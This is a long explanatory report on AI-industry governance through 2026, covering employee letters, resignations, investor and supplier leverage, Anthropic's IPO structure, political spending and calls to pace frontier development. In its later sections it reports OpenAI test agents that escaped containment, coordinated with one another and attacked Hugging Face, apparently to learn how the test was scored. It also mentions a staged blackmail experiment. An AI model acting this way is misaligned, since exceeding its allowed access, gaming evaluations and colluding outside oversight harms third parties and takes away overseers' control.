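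On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of them withheld their names. The Hill quoted their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to commit to four principles, which Engadget summarised:

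- no retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns
- an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators
- a culture of open criticism
- no agreements that forbid employees to criticise the company or disclose risks

The signatories got part of what they asked for. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. California's SB 53 protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an earlier California bill with similar protections, SB 1047, was already before the legislature when the letter appeared, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The letter therefore didn't introduce the idea, though it may have helped lawmakers keep the protections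 in SB 53.

### A staff letter that the bosses signed, 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

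The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The public list showed 267 of the signatories, almost a quarter, as anonymous, but they still count towards their employers' totals. Willison recorded that the total number of signatories later passed 1,300.

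The signatories made a modest demand for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it. Nobody asked a lab to delay a model. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Amodei had also argued in January.

He signed it too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore weak evidence of employees' power over their bosses. It may be better evidence that both groups think someone else should first make slowing down possible.

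Some employees went further than their employers in the comments beside their signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to "coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. OpenAI, in its official endorsement, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends the limited request. He argues that if companies and governments don't prepare the means of slowing down before they need them, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The signatures may also have reassured people at each lab that many of their competitors' staff would welcome an agreement. In the race models, whether a player pauses can depend on whether it believes its rival would also pause. But these employees risked little by signing after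 their chief executive or chief scientist had.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response" to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Altman instead said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause. Since both companies were investigating security failures, they would probably have paused some training even if nobody had signed the letter.

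### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July letter, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

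Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced much of the post. Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to reach superintelligence first. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made a pacing agreement between American labs more achievable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

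A former Anthropic employee told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that leads to a slowdown would hardly help their value.

Coxon described how his colleagues thought rather than exposing misconduct, and other employees could confirm or deny his description. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to later. HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026) reported that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere.

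Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within a day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Accounts differ on whether he left too, but his post reads like an employee's. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and cited what "we say in our latest Risk Report". Nolan also described him and Samuel Marks, another team leader, as current employees. Marks wrote that more senior staff were more worried. It is unclear whether a third colleague had left, since Lichtenberg listed Joe Benton among Anthropic's safety researchers, while Business Standard reported that a "Jon Benton" had quit two weeks earlier.

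Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. In the same post, he stood by the company's safety assessment and said that the company had no plan for what it was trying to build. Readers noticed his statement about the lack of a plan. The writer Cal Newport found replies like this more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

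Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's 2024 resignation post. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer than 150 million people saw Coxon's post, and fewer still agreed with it. But all three figures count views the same way, and Coxon's is more than 20 times the next highest.

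Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. He adds that a belief, true or false, can spread simply because people keep hearing it, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Both explanations are plausible, but a majority already opposed data centres around the time Sharma resigned. Between February and September, the labs disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Coxon also named two companies, gave a deadline and had senior colleagues vouch for him. Any of these could have made the difference.

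Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also cites Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development.

On 12 September Amodei published his call for pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed it. Business Standard called Coxon's resignation the latest trigger for this agreement. Infobae observed that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, but disagreed with him about what to do. Amodei said he had been convinced by the acceleration of AI since the middle of the year and by the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei had also signed the July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for coordinated slowing two days before Coxon resigned. The chief executives were probably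 heading towards this position anyway. Coxon gave them a larger audience and may have hurried them.

He did not get the conditions he wanted. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but any slowdown still depended on other companies and governments.

### Researchers who reject the terms

Some researchers think everyone described so far is having the wrong argument. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, but she did not return. In 2023, Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper rejected the pause letter, saying it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking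 of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

They point out that AI systems already affect medical care, hiring and policing, and that researchers have measured the errors and identified the people they harm. If a company counts only disasters as safety problems, it can meet its own standards while these harms continue. Asked about the harms in Gebru's paper, Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". If there is a 10% chance of extinction, he is right about the scale. But a hospital still has to decide what to do about a biased system it is using today, and a regulator can work on both problems.

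In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tried to measure how researchers divide their attention, using 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Safety meant work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and ethics meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A second pass removed papers in which the topic was only a side issue.

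| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 (share of all papers) | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Papers in 2025 (share of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Uses human studies | 1% | 11% |

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva argues that the field's idea of catastrophe therefore depends on who would suffer. Most frontier safety policies likewise have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes.

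The definitions produce part of this result. The model had to classify most studies of bias in language models as ethics, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. Silva acknowledges the first problem and offers measures that don't depend on the categories. For example, only 3 of 254 papers about race described the harm as a safety problem. The finding that safety has overtaken ethics is less certain because it depends on a difference of 69 papers in 2025. When a second language model checked which papers belonged in the final count, it agreed with the first model 85% of the time, and chance could explain much of that agreement. The growth of safety research from 34 papers to 1,282 is far too large to be a sorting error.

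Ethics papers almost quadrupled while the total number of papers roughly tripled, so safety did not simply push ethics out, though by 2025 ethics had slipped to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. Silva also found only 28 papers, about 1% of the safety total, on biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming and the control of untrustworthy models. That count surely understates the work being done, because the study leaves out preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of it. Still, it suggests that most academic safety research is about understanding and correcting ordinary language models, which is useful whichever danger comes first.

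Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the division for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products with them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long to transform the economy, however fast the models improve, because hospitals, banks and courts can't safely change quickly.

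If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the speed of training matters much less than either side thinks. A country would gain little by training the best model a few months early, and a pause in training would do little to protect anyone. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They also doubt that a superintelligence would escape human control as easily as the lab leaders fear, since people can limit a system's access, monitor it and shut it down without first making its goals perfect.

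The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this view because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better containment and better security at the target are the kind of defence they recommend. Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem for them. A lab that uses its own models to do research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change, so the slow adoption they count on may not slow the labs.

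## How much influence do investors and chip suppliers have?

A lab needs chips and the money to rent them, no matter how much of its research its own models do. Those who supply the chips and money can attach conditions to funding, control access to computing power, hold votes or board seats, fund politicians, and argue publicly for speed. They seldom need to tell labs what to do, because labs make them promises years in advance that make slowing down expensive.

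### Money and chips from the same companies

Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to examine because it published a 335-page prospectus in October 2026, before its IPO. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, tied to performance targets. Funding tied to performance gives a company a reason not to fall behind, though how strong a reason depends on the targets.

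Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and build competing models. These cloud sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic's computing contracts. These are five of the largest:

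| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
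| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a competitor of Anthropic, can also cancel on 90 days' notice. That gives Musk a way to pressure Anthropic that few rivals have. But no supplier is known to have cut off a lab for being too careful, and Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, so no single chipmaker could easily stop it.

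Anthropic's obligation to pay for computing probably matters more than the threat of being cut off. By November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips. Slower training would not reduce those payments, and if it also slowed sales, Anthropic would have less money to make them.

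Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast early in 2026 that if he bought computing power for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold growth, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026.

Chip suppliers also have money at risk. In one kind of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. A supplier that backs such debt wants its customer to keep growing, but can't punish that customer without risking its own money.

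### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. It could do so because OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped design this structure to protect the development of powerful AI from commercial pressure.

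Microsoft gave Altman and his colleagues a way to continue the same work outside OpenAI, where the board had no power. Microsoft already ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

The staff letter made that prospect believable. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman, also signed. If the employees had left, the board would have kept control of OpenAI's models but lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve them.

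Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares, valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Employees may have signed the letter to protect the sale, out of loyalty to Altman, or out of anger at a board that barely explained itself. Since loyalty and money both favoured Altman's return, the letter can't show which mattered more.

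Altman returned after five days. Time attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held equity. It says three directors were behind the firing, two of whom resigned. Sutskever, a fourth director, also lost his seat, which left Adam D'Angelo as the only one of the four still on the board. Microsoft then got a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

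Nobody tried to slow OpenAI down that week, so the episode doesn't prove that investors will defeat any attempt to put safety first, although people often cite it as proof. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and did not mention any danger from AI. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that a loss of trust led to the firing, not concern about safety or the pace of development.

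The episode still suggests that a board that does want to slow a company would have difficulty. It can fire a chief executive in an afternoon, but a slowdown requires months of cooperation from the staff. Such a board would probably do better than OpenAI's if it explained its reasons, had a written rule to cite, and had won over some of the researchers beforehand. But a slowdown would still threaten the value of employees' shares, and they could still leave for a competitor.

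### Shielding a lab from its investors

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Anthropic had set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is designed so that trustees have no financial interest in the company.

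Anthropic's directors run the company, and the trust elects four of the seven through a single special share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do so.

The seven co-founders hold their own special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, so Amodei doesn't control them alone. If the founders can't agree, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement begins to lapse after 90 consecutive days with fewer than three eligible founders.

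Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, but the class of shares intended mainly for strategic partners carries no general vote. The founders have far more formal power, but they also have a financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding at 241 to 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial reason to favour speed but doesn't remove it.

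In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and appoints and can remove its directors. The company is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead on several conditions, including that the foundation's safety committee keep the power to halt a release.

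OpenAI's foundation started with about 26% of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trust, it gets richer as OpenAI's value rises. But OpenAI made its promises to public officials, whereas a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. If the founders' special share counts in such a vote, outside investors can't end the trust without them, but the founders could help abolish the body that oversees them.

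A paper covered by Fortune judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though not a solution to the conflict between profit and mission. One person Fortune interviewed thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax their agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. If he is right, investors could change OpenAI's structure without holding a vote, just by offering less for its shares.

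Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. The company and its founders raised $81.3 billion, and a further $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were waiting for a special sale to cash out their shares. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and most other restrictions end within 180 days. If directors chosen by the trust now ordered a long halt to training, employees could see their own savings fall the same day.

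In other ways the listing may make Anthropic more independent. The company now has other money in the bank, so it relies less on conditional funding from Amazon and Google. Employees who have sold some of their shares can better afford to object, or to leave. Anthropic also has to publish its accounts every quarter, so outsiders can check claims about its costs that they once had to take on trust.

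Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders who lose money in a slowdown will therefore find it hard to claim they weren't warned. However, under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so people who fear that Anthropic is going too fast would have to buy shares before suing on those grounds.

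### Andreessen's case for acceleration

Some investors want to change what the public and politicians think, as well as what individual companies do. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen argues that economic growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says lasting growth has to come from technology because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks markets direct technology better than planners can, because no planner knows what millions of buyers and sellers know. He considers AI the most important technology because intelligence helps with every other problem, including disease. He concludes that slowing AI will cost lives, and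 that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas behind a long campaign against technology. Four months earlier, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called it a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill people, because AI is a computer program and not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival.

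His best point is that delay does harm, and people who favour caution often skip it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later means about 6 million more deaths. But more than 8 billion people are alive, so a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over 8 million lives on average. The argument for speed therefore holds only if the risk is close to zero or delay does nothing to reduce it.

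Andreessen believes the risk is close to zero, but his "category error" argument doesn't establish that, because a program can do damage without being alive or wanting to survive. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their operators had lost control of them, whether or not the agents wanted anything.

### Super PACs

Andreessen has also spent heavily on elections, contributing $116 million with his business partner Ben Horowitz in the 2026 cycle, mainly to Republicans. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). All four helped fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The network wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

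Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the super PAC, Leading the Future, raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. Its main opponent was Public First, a network that supports stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of that network. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profits of this kind generally don't, so Public First's full funding is harder to trace.

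The two networks fought mostly in primaries and largely withdrew from direct support for candidates before the general election. These are some of the races in which they spent money, with figures from Miller and colleagues, Fox News and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*:

| Candidate | Group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First, over $1.6 million for her in the primary | Won |
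| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for him in the primary | Won |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Leading the Future, pledged millions against him in the primary | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina | Leading the Future, over $2 million for her | Lost with 46.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for her | Won the primary, lost in November |
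| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for him | Lost in November |

Dozens of other candidates backed by Leading the Future won, but WIRED found that the group had saved most of its money for candidates already expected to win. It lost most of the competitive races it entered. Its success rate means little because it could choose safe seats, and its losses don't prove much either, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and took both chambers of Congress. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, so support from the industry may have hurt some candidates.

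The money may have had more effect on people the super PAC never opposed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Bores had championed AI regulation in New York, and other state legislators will have noticed his defeat. If Haworth is right, some lawmakers will decide not to introduce bills, an effect that is hard to measure. The November results may have made the threat less frightening. Brockman had also backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to the New York Times.

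### What share prices can show

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that, according to the investor Gene Munster, several major AI stocks fell between 4% and 8% afterwards. Munster thought the fall was excessive because he saw the proposal as slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, said the debate had not changed his forecast for chip demand, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed slowing down.

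The midterm elections took place on Tuesday 3 November. The Nasdaq index rose on Wednesday and then had its worst day since April 2025.

| Date | Share or index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Broadcom | −4.8% |
| 14 September | CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | almost +14% |
| 4 November | Nasdaq Composite | +1.44% |
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% |
| 5 November | S&P 500 | −4.4% |
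| 5 November | Nvidia | −9.3% |
| 5 November | AMD | −17.3% |
| 5 November | CoreWeave (data centres) | −9.8% |

A sudden fall in a company's share price after news suggests that investors expect lower profits, but it doesn't show exactly what they expect. If a real slowdown would halve Broadcom's value, a fall of 4.8% means that investors think a slowdown is about 10 percentage points more likely than before. If a slowdown would reduce Broadcom's value by only a tenth, the same fall means that they think it is 48 points more likely. CrowdStrike's rise is also ambiguous, because investors may have decided that AI was more dangerous than they had thought and that companies would pay more for protection, without expecting anyone to slow down.

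The November fall is even harder to interpret. Fisher and Oliveira, in *Nasdaq plunges 5.5% as AI concerns erase post-midterm gains*, linked it to fears that a Democratic Congress would regulate AI more strictly. They noted that data-centre and chip stocks had already fallen on Wednesday while the index rose, which fits that explanation. But IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) also listed rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm as factors.

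Even if politics was the main cause, investors were worrying about restrictions on building data centres, and those restrictions would affect training only later. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

None of these prices can show whether a slowdown would be wise. A rule that prevented a disaster might well lower Nvidia's profits and share price while leaving the public better off. The September falls didn't directly hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, whose leaders had both backed pacing, because neither company was listed. Anthropic has since listed, so a fall could now hurt it directly. Yet two months after Amodei's proposal, investors paid more for its shares than the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. Either they doubted that he would slow down much or they didn't expect a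 slowdown to cost them much.

### Could slower training raise profits?

The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság took the second view. Its *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and suggested that the delay could please shareholders. It said that only 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. The rest went on training, research, free users and other things, so slower development could leave more money for the models that already earn revenue.

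The 27% comes from the prospectus. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, and its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. The 73% is the remainder, so it includes more than training. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude took at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split.

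Anthropic could bring in more revenue by training less and selling the freed computing time to customers, who it says want more than it has. Training less wouldn't save much money soon, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips anyway. It took in $16.29 billion in those six months, almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it moved a tenth of that $5.93 billion to serving customers and earned the same rate, it would gain about $4 billion in revenue, before paying its partners' fees. The gain would be smaller if customers wouldn't buy that much more at current prices.

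The gain might also be brief. Businesses pay for Claude partly because it is among the best models, and they could switch if a competitor kept training and overtook it. A lab that slows down alone would gain revenue now but lose customers later. If every leading lab slowed down together, each could earn more from its existing models with less fear of being overtaken. An agreement on pacing could therefore benefit the labs financially as well as improve safety.

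Rising borrowing costs have given companies more reason to care about what they spend. Világgazdaság reported that AI-related borrowing had passed $500 billion in 2026. Over three months, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out data centres, rose by 5.57 percentage points, compared with 1.78 points for Oracle, a much larger company. Expensive borrowing can slow data centre construction even if no government or lab decides to slow down.

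Chip suppliers have less to gain from a slowdown than the labs' shareholders do. If labs train less, they can serve more customers with the chips they already have and put off buying new ones. Tan expects growing use of finished models to keep demand for chips strong, but suppliers would prefer that labs also keep training new models. Nvidia and Broadcom bought Anthropic shares in November, so they would share in any extra profit. But the six companies in that placement invested a total of $26 billion, and Broadcom's leases with Anthropic alone are worth about six times that.

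## Who followed and who resisted the 2026 call to slow frontier AI?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of most of its largest companies replied publicly within days. Some were his competitors, and some also supplied Anthropic with chips or money. Most liked the general idea. Altman promised to copy one part of the plan, while Zuckerberg and Huang opposed any coordinated slowdown.

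### The July attack and the first proposals

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Without being asked to, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

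Outsiders had little time to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit first got two days on site, then four more over later visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these complaints come from the investigators.

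Earlier warnings about losing control of AI had relied on predictions or on staged experiments, such as Anthropic's fictional blackmail case, but the attack on Hugging Face had a real victim. In 2019, critics had accused OpenAI of hinting at GPT-2's dangers without evidence, a complaint nobody could make about this attack. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

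That July, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that it would develop test procedures and check models for dangers to national security. Hassabis based the idea on bodies like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under a government regulator's supervision. He thought the AI industry would probably have to fund the new body too, so that it could afford good engineers and enough computing power for large tests. AI companies would then be paying the organisation that tests them, and the tests would slow development only if somebody could act on the results.

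Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already asked for mandatory national safety requirements and supported international work on "when and how development should slow or stop".

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went after targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could hijack computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

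Each reason depends on the other. There would be less need to slow down if models were improving quickly but reliably did what people wanted, or if they misbehaved but improved slowly enough that the labs had time to fix them. Amodei had reasonable evidence for both reasons, but not for his timetable, because one attack can't show when a much worse one will become possible.

He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and mentioned milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This was tactful as well as cautious, because Altman could agree with the essay without accepting that OpenAI was unusually careless.

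The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so the companies would need a waiver from the government.
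3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of everyone else. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Huamani adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

The first step is the only one a company can take alone. It lets evaluators report that a lab is rushing, but only steps two and three limit speed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* noted that AI companies were presenting evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development". A lab head could therefore support this step, the most concrete part of the plan to slow down, and keep training at the same speed.

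Amodei was also vague about how much he wanted companies to slow down. He wrote in bold type that they must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. A few paragraphs later, he described pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. This vagueness made agreement easier but less meaningful, because a company that believes it already takes adequate time can accept the second version without changing its schedule.

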